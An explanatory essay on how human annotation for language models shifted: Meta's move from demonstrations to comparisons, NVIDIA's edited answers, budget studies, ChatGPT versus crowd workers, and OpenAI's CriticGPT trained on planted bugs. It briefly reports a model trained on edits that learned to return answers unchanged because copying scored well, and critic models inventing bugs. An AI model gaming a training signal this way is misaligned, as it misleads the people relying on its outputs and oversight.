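The sample's size is a fairly minor problem, even though 180 is less than 1% of the demonstrations. If the model had won exactly half of the 180 contests, the margin of error would have been about seven points either way, small enough to show that the model and the annotators were close. But Touvron and colleagues did not report a win rate. "Often competitive" could describe a model that wins half the time or one that wins only a third of the time, and a model that wins a third of the time has not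 reached the writing limit.

The people who built the model also judged the answers. They do not mention hiding who wrote each answer, or say whether the 180 prompts were new to the model. If the prompts came from the training data, the model had already been trained on the annotators' answers twice.

It is also unclear why the result was surprising, since successful imitation should produce a model that writes about as well as the people it learned from. This hardly matters for Meta's decision, though. A lab deciding whether to buy another 27,000 answers from the same people should care whether those answers would still be better than the model's.

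The finding applies only to these annotators and the kinds of request they handled. Llama 2 was weak at programming. Before fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version solved 30% of the problems in a standard coding test, while OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 67%. A competent programmer could presumably have written better code than Llama 2 long after the vendors' annotators had stopped writing better emails than it did.

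### Why choosing might beat writing

Touvron and colleagues give roughly this general argument for the switch. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates them picks up their worst writing along with their best. Imitation also limits the model to the level of the most skilled annotators. But people can judge writing that is better than they could produce themselves, so comparisons can teach a model to write better than even the best annotators.

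The claim about bad work is sound. If one demonstration in ten is careless, a model that imitates its demonstrations perfectly will be careless about one time in ten. But Meta had other ways to deal with this. It already had content managers who read the annotations, fixed small faults and rejected answers that needed major changes. It could have hired more of them, or trained only on its best writers' work.

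Comparisons let the lab mark bad answers as bad, and Meta used this in a method called rejection sampling. The model wrote many answers to a prompt, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and the researchers trained the model to reproduce it. Supervised fine-tuning thus continued after the annotators stopped writing. The model now wrote the answers, and the annotators' preferences, captured by the reward model, determined which ones it learned from. The third version of the assistant learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at rhyming poems. The researchers fixed this by bringing back the best answers from earlier versions.

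The ceiling claim is too strong, and the best evidence against it comes from Llama 2. After about 1,000 demonstrations involving dates, the model could place much of its knowledge in time, far beyond those examples. It could also plan a sequence of calls to software tools, which no annotator had demonstrated. The model acquired most of these abilities in pretraining rather than from annotators, and the demonstrations taught it when to use them. A ceiling is more plausible for qualities like style and care, because these depend on which of many possible writers the model imitates.

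Touvron and colleagues argue that people can judge work they couldn't produce themselves, just as most of us can appreciate and criticize art without being accomplished artists. The analogy works for a poem or a friendly email, but much less well for an answer about a drug dose. Someone looking at a painting has everything they need in front of them, whereas a reader of medical advice may need to know things that aren't on the page. Readers also needed outside knowledge to spot the small errors in the Anthropic assistant's account of the word "gaol".

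The researchers also suggest that annotators are "arguably" more consistent when choosing between responses than when writing them, but they did not measure this. Nor did they test their final models against their annotators' writing. They cite two other studies for the claim that models now surpass annotators in certain tasks. In one of these, ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at labeling text, which is weak evidence about writing. The researchers instead compared their largest Llama 2 assistant with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. Annotators preferred the Llama 2 assistant 36% of the time and ChatGPT about 32% of the time, and called the rest ties.

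Many on the team initially preferred demonstrations, because a written answer contains more information than a choice between answers. Touvron and colleagues write that reinforcement learning won them over, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". They do not publish prices, so it is hard to say how much of the decision came from the limits of annotators' writing and how much from comparisons being better value for money.

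### Judging as the answers converged

Annotators who compared two answers also recorded how strong their preference was. The researchers held back 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch to test how often the reward model picked the same answer as the annotator. Meta had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and the table shows how each did on its own test set.

| Annotator's verdict on the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
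|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

A reward model could hardly do well on the bottom row, because people who cannot tell two answers apart pick almost at random, and no model can predict random choices. The steady decline from the top row to the bottom is probably a good sign about the annotators, because it suggests they knew when they were guessing.

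Near-ties made up a growing share of the comparisons. Touvron and colleagues attributed this to the model's improvement, which left annotators choosing between two equally good answers. But the batches also grew from about 5,600 comparisons to almost 250,000 as the vendors brought in more people, and newcomers may be unsure more often. The researchers took the two answers from different versions of the model and asked annotators for harder prompts over time, both of which should have made near-ties rarer. Since near-ties increased anyway, the researchers' explanation is probably at least partly right.

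Even so, it is not clear that the annotators were reaching the limit of their ability to judge. A near-tie can mean that the answers are equally good, and it would show a limit only if one answer was better in a way the annotator missed. Specialists could test this by independently judging a sample of the near-ties. If they agreed on the winners, the annotators had been missing something. Touvron and colleagues report no such test.

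Agreement between raters also fell as the models became more alike. When three annotators rated the same pair of answers for helpfulness on a seven-point scale, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure related to Cohen's kappa. Agreement was lowest for closely matched models, such as the largest Llama 2 assistant and ChatGPT, and highest for pairs in which one model was clearly better. An agreement of 0.37 is modest but well above zero, so people could still see some differences between the best assistants. More comparisons were also worth buying, because the reward models were still improving at the largest amount of data tested.

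### The same vendors, a different task

Meta switched its annotators from writing demonstrations to comparing answers, but kept hiring them from vendors. It did not turn to professionals for the comparisons or have software make them. Touvron and colleagues do not say whether the people who had written demonstrations moved to comparisons, but the tests for new annotators covered both skills. Candidates took a timed exam in grammar, reading and writing. They then ranked and graded answers, and had to agree with the researchers on roughly 80% of the questions. Finally, they wrote answers to at least six prompts.

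Annotators still had to write the prompt for each comparison. Meta's spending on annotation probably went up. Meta collected about 51 comparisons for every demonstration, so even if a demonstration cost ten times as much as a comparison, Meta would have spent about five times as much on comparisons as on demonstrations.

Rising capability plausibly changed what Meta's annotators did without replacing them. In 2023, Meta's demand for people to write demonstrations fell to nothing, while the number of annotators working on comparisons was growing.

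### From writers to editors

Scialom told Latent Space that the next generation, Llama 3, had basically no human-written answers in its post-training (the training that follows pretraining). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a small amount of human-curated data, but most of the fine-tuning data came from models. This included answers to prompts that annotators had written, with the reward model picking the best of 10 to 30 attempts.

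Human writing returned to the training data as part of the comparison task. After Llama 3's annotators picked the better of two answers, Meta encouraged them to improve it, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. The edited answer ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Meta also stopped using near-ties, keeping only the pairs in which the annotator had rated one answer better or significantly better than the other.

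An annotator who could not have written a better answer from scratch could still correct a date or cut a pointless paragraph in the model's answer, and the result would be better than anything the model had produced. Meta does not report how much these edits helped or how many annotators made them. It did find that its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, gained nothing from training on code it had written itself until the researchers added a way to test the code. Smaller models did improve by imitating the larger one. So a model can replace human demonstrators for smaller models, but the strongest model needs some other source of correction.

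Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, made editing a job of its own. The chipmaker NVIDIA, where they work, hired more than 7,000 annotators through Scale AI and a translation company called Translated. The process had four steps:

1. Between three and five people each wrote a few sentences on what was good or bad about a model's answer. NVIDIA barred them from using language models.
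2. The researchers kept the three opinions that agreed best, having noticed that the outliers were usually mistaken.
3. They set aside answers that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, since an editor could not meaningfully improve them, and those that most had called unhelpful, since someone would have to rewrite them from scratch.
4. A separate group of annotators edited the remaining answers to fix the faults that the reviewers had described.

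NVIDIA used the resulting 14,461 edited answers to train one model to criticize answers and another to revise them. Some of the original answers came from quite small models, so they were probably easier to improve than answers from a leading lab's models.

Early on, many editors ignored the reviewers and changed whatever they disliked. These edits shortened the answers by about 120 characters on average, and Wang and colleagues suspect that deleting text was easier than writing it. The first model trained on the edits often returned the original answer unchanged, probably because the editors had kept most of the words and copying therefore scored well in training. Demonstrations alone were not enough, so the researchers also trained the model on comparisons between good edits and bad or missing ones.

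Apple, like Meta and NVIDIA, kept people to choose between responses. In Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, Lambert found that all three relied on a mixture of model-written data and human preference labels, with a lot of filtering.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

If comparisons are better value than demonstrations even when people write better than the model, Meta would have had reason to switch before its model caught up with its annotators. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Balancing the Budget*, from more than 1,000 training runs. They trained small models, under 10 billion parameters, on four tasks: summarizing, being helpful, following precise instructions and grade-school math. Each run had a budget of 100 to 20,000 examples, split in varying proportions between demonstrations and comparisons.

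With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, results were better when most of the money went to comparisons, often about three for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Spending nothing on demonstrations was a mistake, especially in math. The reason has to do with the training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same formula for the chance that answer A beats answer B as an ordinary reward model does, but it computes the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ from the language model itself:

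$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this training began, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method discourages the model from drifting from that copy. A pretrained model tended to answer math problems with just a number or phrase, even when told to show its steps. Writing out the steps would have required a large change from the frozen copy, so training on comparisons alone changed the model only a little. When the researchers first spent a tenth or less of the budget on demonstrations, the frozen copy already wrote in the right format, and scores on the math test rose by 15–20%.

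These experiments weaken the case that comparisons became the better purchase for Meta only once its model wrote as well as its annotators. After a modest number of demonstrations, small models gained more from comparisons than from further demonstrations, and this did not depend on the models matching their annotators. Meta's 27,540 demonstrations were far more than enough to teach a format. But Raghavendra and colleagues did not test large models or budgets close to Meta's, and their math demonstrations and comparisons came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instead of people.

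The result also depends on relative prices. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison, so a demonstration costs about 0.75 to 1.5 times as much as a comparison. At these prices, comparisons are the better choice after the initial demonstrations. Demonstrations would be better on a small budget, or if they became much cheaper than comparisons.

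Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, tested how much the exact division of the annotation budget matters, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. They counted a division as good enough if the resulting model scored at least 90% as well as the best one. On most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the range from no demonstrations to only demonstrations was good enough. This share was generally larger for larger models and when demonstrations were more expensive. Part of the effect of size is arithmetic, since a model with a higher best score can lose more points and still be within 10% of it.

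If this holds at larger scales, a lab can largely choose whichever mixture is cheaper or easier to organize. Two labs with equally capable models could then pay for very different amounts of human writing and end up with similar assistants, which is a reason not to read too much into when any one lab stopped paying for it.

Labs could save more by having a model do the choosing as well. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested human comparisons, at an estimated $1.30 each, against model-made ones at one to two cents. When used to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the machine comparisons worked at least as well as the human ones at every budget up to $1,000, though their benefits leveled off within a few hundred dollars. Human comparisons kept helping as the budget grew. At $13,000 they overtook the best machine result on helpfulness for two of the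 three models, but they never caught up on summarization.

The summarization result probably overstates how badly people did. The human labels came from OpenAI's 2020 project, so the new models had to imitate winning summaries written by models that were six years old by the time of the experiment. The machine comparisons ranked summaries from a much newer model. A lab today would ask people to compare its current model's answers, which nobody did in this experiment. Training on another set of human preferences, inferred from votes on Reddit comments, made all three models less helpful than before. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for which NVIDIA paid annotators to follow written guidelines, worked much better.

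### What people still write by hand

Prompts are the largest category of work left to people. Annotators wrote them for Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Meta made them harder as the model improved, to expose its weaknesses. But annotators are not the only source, since NVIDIA took its prompts from conversations that users of ChatGPT and similar assistants had chosen to share.

People also write corrections and criticism, as well as small sets of demonstrations for a format or language the model has not yet mastered. Linguists and native speakers supplied 2.4% of Llama 3's fine-tuning data in languages other than English, and they mostly wrote prompts. For very long documents, Meta relied mainly on model-written examples because reading the documents was too tedious and slow for annotators to be practical, according to a passage that Latent Space quotes from the Llama 3 paper.

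## Language models take over routine text labeling from crowd workers

Meta's annotators lost one task in 2023 but kept another. That same year, a general-purpose chatbot proved able to do the whole job of crowd workers who sorted short texts into categories. This sorting is routine work on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. A buyer posts a few thousand tweets or reviews, and workers mark each one as relevant or irrelevant, or as positive or negative. The buyer then uses the labels to train or test a small classifier.

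### ChatGPT against Mechanical Turk

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) was an early direct comparison of ChatGPT and crowd workers. It used 6,183 texts, made up of tweets about how social media platforms moderate content, tweets by members of the US Congress, and newspaper articles. The tasks ranged in difficulty from yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tweet was about content moderation, to choosing among 14 "frames", or angles from which a text presents an issue.

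Three kinds of labeler worked from the same written instructions:

- Three political science students, whom the researchers had trained, supplied the reference labels.
- Mechanical Turk workers did the same tasks for pay. All were in the US and had Amazon's Masters qualification and an approval rate above 90%. No worker could label more than a fifth of the tweets for a task.
- OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, labeled one text at a time and saw no worked examples.

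On average, the model matched the reference labels about 25 percentage points more often than the workers did. Its labels cost less than $0.003 each, about a thirtieth of the Mechanical Turk price of roughly nine cents. Gilardi and colleagues also collected two labels per text from each kind of labeler and counted how often they matched. For the model, they did this at two settings of "temperature", which controls how random its output is.

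| Labelers | How often two labels matched |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 56% |
| Trained students | 79% |
| Model, default temperature | 91% |
| Model, low temperature | 97% |

The last two rows compare two answers from the same model, which is like asking one person the same question twice. The 97% figure therefore means that the model's answers had little random variation, not that they were right. On the newest tweets, from January 2023, the model was right only 59% of the time about whether a tweet concerned content moderation. It kept mislabeling tweets about the suspension of particular users, which the researchers attributed to a lack of examples in the instructions.

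### Who decides the right label

Accuracy in this study means agreement with the trained students. If the students had misread a category, the model could have scored well only by making the same mistake. Gilardi and colleagues counted only the texts on which both students agreed. The students disagreed about a fifth of the time, so this excluded many texts, presumably the hardest ones.

Because the students had no score of their own, the objection rules out any claim that the model was as good as they were. It weakens the comparison with the crowd much less. The researchers had invented most of the categories for their own project, and the students' labels were the best available record of what those categories meant. A labeler that matches those labels 25 percentage points more often than the crowd is more useful to the researchers, whether or not the categories capture anything true beyond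 the project.

Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, used a question with a known answer. He took 500 tweets that US senators had posted before the 2020 election and asked labelers to guess each senator's party. GPT-4 was more accurate than every individual crowd worker, the pooled answer of ten workers, and two political scientists. The political scientists did not specialize in American politics, though, and some of the tweets may well have been in GPT-4's training data. The task also draws on wide general knowledge, where one would expect a language model to do best.

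In a trial run without strict quality checks, the crowd workers' accuracy was indistinguishable from chance. Törnberg then admitted only workers with Masters status, planted questions with obvious answers, and rejected anyone who missed one or whose accuracy looked like guessing. After that, the pooled answer of ten workers beat the two political scientists, so the quality of the labels depended heavily on how the buyer ran the task. GPT-4 still beat the workers under the strict checks, so poor management doesn't explain its lead, but the lead would have looked far larger without those checks.

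### Paying people for a model's answers

Crowd workers could use ChatGPT too. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, used to call Mechanical Turk "artificial artificial intelligence" because people did work that seemed to come from a computer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tested whether Mechanical Turk workers were now using ChatGPT to do that work. Around June 1, 2023, they paid workers a dollar each to summarize medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes and trained a detector on summaries written by ChatGPT and summaries of the same abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed.

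Workers had used a language model for an estimated 33% to 46% of the summaries, depending on how strict the detector's setting was. With only 46 summaries by 44 workers, the statistical uncertainty is wider, from about 20% to about 61%. The detector seems to have worked, since it flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

When crowd workers hand tasks to a language model, the case for hiring them weakens, even on tasks where people would do better than the model. Suppose unaided people are right 90% of the time and the model 80%. If 40% of workers use the model, the crowd's labels are right 86% of the time, but the buyer still pays the human price. At nine cents a label, the buyer pays 15 cents for each label a person made, and can't tell which ones those are. Voting also corrects fewer errors, because workers who consulted the same model share its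 mistakes.

Keeping workers from using a model can lower the quality of their summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, found that about a third of 168 workers used a model for the same kind of summary. Among another 720 workers, asking them directly not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image cut the estimated rate from 28% to 16%. But the summaries that looked model-written kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, against 31% for the human ones, and among workers who wrote unaided, those told not to use a model kept fewer than the others. A buyer who only wanted good summaries therefore had no reason to stop workers from using models, and it made more sense to prompt a model directly. Preventing model use still mattered to buyers who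 wanted to know how people summarize, since the model-written summaries were much more alike.

By 2025 the rate of suspected model use depended heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each platform. They suspected 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a model, compared with 8% on Prolific, based mostly on patterns of copying and pasting. Both groups were in the US, had approval ratings above 98%, and could open the same chatbots, so better models can't explain the difference. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which may mean that some of the Mechanical Turk participants were not separate people.

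Both experiments asked people to write. Workers may well use chatbots less for routine labeling, because picking a category takes a second or two and pasting the text into a chatbot would save very little time. Carelessness is a more likely problem in that work. In Xu and Malkin's study, only 67% of suspected model users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of other participants, although every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. The suspected users had probably used a model for the written answers and rushed through the rest themselves.

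*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had seen answers they believed were written by models, and six of the 44 had left them in their data without special treatment. Screening crowd workers can also be expensive. For a task about whether "they" refers to one person or several, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports excluding 23 of 41 crowd workers, mainly for inattention. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students.

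### Models and crowds as raters in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 comparisons used models that are now long out of date, and more recent work is less favorable to crowd workers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used no reference standard. They took one yes-or-no classification from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. All three were PhD students, and each labeled every text independently. Thirteen models labeled the same texts from the same instructions.

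The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but works for any number of raters. They split the tasks into two groups of seven by how well the students agreed. The last column excludes Mistral 7B, an older, weaker model.

| Tasks | Students with each other | Models with students |
|---|---|---|
| Students agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Students agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

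Models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and both had trouble with the same texts. When two students gave a text the same label, the average model matched the third student 89% of the time on the easier group of tasks. When the two disagreed, it matched the third 66% of the time. So when a model and a person disagree, that is poor evidence that the model is wrong.

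Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who labeled 20 texts from each study. The workers had trouble with the same ambiguous texts as the other labelers, but they agreed with the students consistently less than the models did. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots, so crude cheating is unlikely to fully explain the lower agreement. The results still call for caution because the students had no training in the tasks, and a practiced team would probably have been harder for the models to match. The researchers also drafted the instructions with GPT-5.5's help, which might have produced wording that suits models, though the main results held on three studies with the original, more detailed instructions.

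The largest improvement came from rewriting the instructions. On a task about discussions of an adversary's domestic politics, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 after they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. They were relabeling texts they had already seen, which probably helped, but several models with no memory of the first round also reached 0.54 to 0.64. A buyer who clarified the instructions while replacing a crowd with a model could easily credit the model with both gains.

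Judging an assistant's replies is closer to what AI labs buy. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 to score assistants on behaviors such as asking a clarifying question when a request leaves out something important. The model deducted points using a rubric. As a check, 468 Prolific workers rated 900 of the replies, with about five ratings for each. Agreement with the workers' average score was higher for o3 (alpha of 0.583) than for a single worker compared with the average of the others (0.320).

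Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself, since a consistent rater with typical opinions will track an average more closely than most individuals can. The result suggests that a lab would do better to buy one score from o3 than one from a Prolific worker, but it does not show that o3 judges better than five workers together. Sturgeon and colleagues tended to side with o3 when they read through the disagreements, though they had also designed the rubric.

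### Texts that models still label badly

Routine labeling needs a careful reader with ordinary knowledge, but some labeling needs a specialist. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on material from finance, law and biomedicine that specialists had already labeled by consensus. Four models from 2024 and early 2025, prompted to answer directly, averaged between 64% and 69% accuracy. All scored at least 84% on contract clauses, but none scored above 47% on a second legal dataset. Asking them to reason step by step lowered all four averages slightly. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are a poor guide to how current ones would perform. The study deliberately left out crowd workers, who would probably have done worse, so the results are a reason to hire specialists rather than to bring back the crowd.

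Another difficulty is that people can reasonably disagree about a label. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one rater at a time in a group with a model and checked whether agreement within the group changed. On film ratings, the model was statistically equivalent to one more person. On claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the researchers could not establish equivalence, but this does not show that the model was different. The film test may also be easy to pass, since tastes vary so much that swapping in almost any plausible rater might change agreement little.

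A model that can pass as one human rater still cannot replace a hundred, because its answers cluster, as the crowd workers' model-written summaries did. In Xu and Malkin's survey, about 30% of the themes in human answers about drone data concerned having the data deleted, compared with 11% in the suspected model answers. This clustering is a problem for a lab that uses comparisons to learn what its customers prefer, because the lab needs to know the range of opinions as well as the typical one.

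### Sending people only the hard cases

Buyers need not choose between a model and people for the whole job. They can have several models label everything and pay a person to look where the models disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used this method on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Six models labeled 6,595 utterances, and the researchers scored the disagreement on each utterance $u$ as

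$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$ and $n$ is the number of models. The score is 0 if all six agree and 1 if they give six different labels. A five-to-one split scores about 0.25 and a three-to-three split about 0.39.

Experts then spent a few hours labeling a selection of the high-disagreement cases and writing down their reasons, and a model used this work to rewrite the labeling instructions. With the new instructions, the models matched the experts' consensus labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions the experts had refined over six months of weekly meetings. The models still differed from the consensus on about a third of the labels, so they were not yet ready to replace the experts.

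This arrangement misses errors that all the models share, because they produce no disagreement and never reach a person. Nakamura and colleagues recommend a similar procedure but begin by having people label a small random sample, which would catch some of these errors. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labeling historical documents, cites evidence that people who are shown a model's label tend to defer to it, feel more confident, and work no faster. The paper therefore also uses agreement between independent models, rather than one model's confidence in its own labels, as its signal of quality.

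### Separating capability from price

In the 2023 results, the model was both more accurate and cheaper than crowd workers, so it is hard to tell which advantage led a buyer to switch. As a rough illustration, suppose a crowd worker answers a two-way question correctly 60% of the time and the model 85%. Matching the model would take a majority vote of about 25 independent workers. At nine cents each, they would cost $2.25, roughly 750 times the model's price of about a third of a cent. The lower price per label accounts for a factor of about 30 and the higher accuracy for a factor of about 25, and either would have been enough reason to switch.

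Cases in which the cheaper labeler is worse are more informative. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) compares human and model scoring of transcripts of people telling stories. Human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.872, and the larger models agreed with them at 0.725 to 0.794. The researchers still had the best model score all 414 transcripts, which cost under 5 yuan and took 24 hours instead of an estimated 69. They needed a model that was good enough, which ruled out a smaller one at 0.530, and beyond that they decided based on time and money.

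Language models are not always cheaper than crowd workers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the cost of labeling one example at about £0.41 for a crowd of three people, no more than a quarter of a cent for a small model on one's own hardware, and about $0.36 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. One answer from GPT-5.2 Pro therefore costs roughly twice as much as one worker's, so a buyer who chooses it is paying for quality. A buyer who chooses the small model may simply be saving money, and has to check that it is good enough. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends repeating this check for every new task, comparing the model with people who have had some training.

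AI labs have documented fewer decisions to replace crowd workers with language models than academics have. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) reports that the company was using GPT-4 to make moderation decisions and help refine its policies. Policy experts label a small set of examples, GPT-4 labels the same set from the written policy, and the experts rewrite the policy wherever a disagreement exposes an ambiguity. OpenAI can then train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. Its reasons for using GPT-4 were to label more consistently, revise policies in hours instead of months, and spare moderators from disturbing material. It did not cite better judgment as a reason. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that GPT-4 performed about as well as lightly trained moderators in OpenAI's tests, and that well-trained moderators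 did better in every area, often narrowly.

Anthropic had already replaced human comparisons about harm in 2022 with a method it called Constitutional AI. A model chose the less harmful of two answers using a short list of written principles, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. Together with Meta's use of model-written answers for Llama 3, this shows models taking over three specific kinds of work, namely demonstrations, judgments against a written policy, and comparisons about harm. Lambert describes labs continuing to spend money on human comparisons, which suggests that they did not think a model could yet take over the rest.

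## Programmers as labelers of code, and the errors they miss

Most careful readers can learn to sort tweets, but people who can't program are unlikely to be able to judge whether a program works. Albergotti and Matsakis (2023) reported in *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60% of them produced general training data such as labeled images and audio clips. The other 40%, roughly 400 people, were programmers who created examples of software work.

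OpenAI had already trained a coding model, Codex, on public code from GitHub. Such code shows the finished program but rarely how the programmer arrived at it. OpenAI seemed to want demonstrations that included this reasoning. A South American developer who took its five-hour, unpaid hiring test said he had to explain his approach to each problem in written English before writing the solution. If he found a bug, he had to describe what was wrong and how to correct it, rather than simply fix it.

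OpenAI needed programmers because it wanted a model that could do software work, which generalists could never have demonstrated. No earlier annotators had done this job, so the programmers were not replacing people whose skills the model had surpassed. Their work supplemented free scraped code, at a time when Codex was mainly used to autocomplete lines for programmers in GitHub's Copilot.

The hiring standard was also modest, since contractors like these typically had no computer science degree or advanced coding knowledge, according to Albergotti and Matsakis. If the lab's model had caught up with ordinary programmers, the lab would hardly have hired several hundred more of them. Wages probably better explain the choice of regions, because American technology companies were increasingly hiring engineers in Latin America to save money.

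### Planting bugs to test the reviewers

Once ChatGPT was writing code, contractors also had to judge it, and OpenAI's researchers wanted to know how many errors the contractors missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code. They compared it with contractors from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

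Nobody can count the bugs that a reviewer missed without knowing which bugs were there. The researchers therefore paid contractors to break working code, in a process they called tampering:

1. A contractor edited one or more subtle bugs into an answer by ChatGPT and described each as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the result and checked that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
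3. The same contractor ranked three model-written critiques of the broken code alongside a critique made from their own descriptions. They rated each one on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train the critic with RLHF.

The planted bugs also made the contractors' comparisons more reliable. When contractors compared two critiques of ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect the noisier comparisons were the cause.

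This is fairly good evidence that experienced programmers were limited in their ability to judge code reviews, since they could not consistently rank two reviews until someone told them what was wrong with the code. But OpenAI's remedy did not require better programmers. It is much easier to put a bug into a program on purpose than to find one that someone else left there, so the existing contractors could insert bugs themselves and record what a good review should find.

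### What the critic caught

The researchers tested critiques on two sets of bugs: planted bugs they had held back, and naturally occurring bugs from ChatGPT's normal labeling process, where a contractor had given an answer a low score and pointed out a clear fault. The natural bugs were less severe and easier to spot, as one would expect, since a person had already found them.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to another contractor's 63% of the time on the natural bugs, and they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time on the planted bugs. Models also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the paid reviewers did. The contractors did not know who had written each critique, and none rated their own.

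The 63% figure is weaker evidence than the count of planted bugs. Contractors from the same pool had supplied the rankings that trained CriticGPT, so it had learned to write the kind of critique they liked. For the planted bugs, the judge only had to check whether the critique mentioned a particular known fault. An earlier critic had sometimes missed these bugs, which if anything put the models at a disadvantage. CriticGPT had trained on similar bugs, but ordinary ChatGPT had not, and it still caught many more than the contractors.

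McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on many ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a fault serious enough to lower its rating substantially, which came to hundreds of errors. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

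The two percentages cover different sets of answers, so they don't show that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. The 24% includes only answers that the critic had flagged. Suppose that it flagged a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, and that every bad answer was in that quarter. Unaided reviewers who found fault with 6% of the whole set would then have found fault with 24% of that quarter too. In that case the critic would have pointed reviewers to the bad answers without helping them see any errors they couldn't have seen alone. That would still be useful to a lab with many answers to check. Either way, the first annotators had given the top rating to answers with serious errors.

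### Bugs caught and bugs invented

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also a trivial complaint or a bug that doesn't exist. Models made many more spurious complaints than people did. CriticGPT made fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered its rate quite high.

They built a search procedure to control the trade-off. Each comment in a critique has to start by quoting a passage of the code. The procedure forces the critic to begin a quotation, generates four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of those in the same way. After four rounds it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques, and it chooses the one with the highest value of

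$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $h$ is the number of quoted passages. A larger $\lambda$ favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs and invent more. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique.

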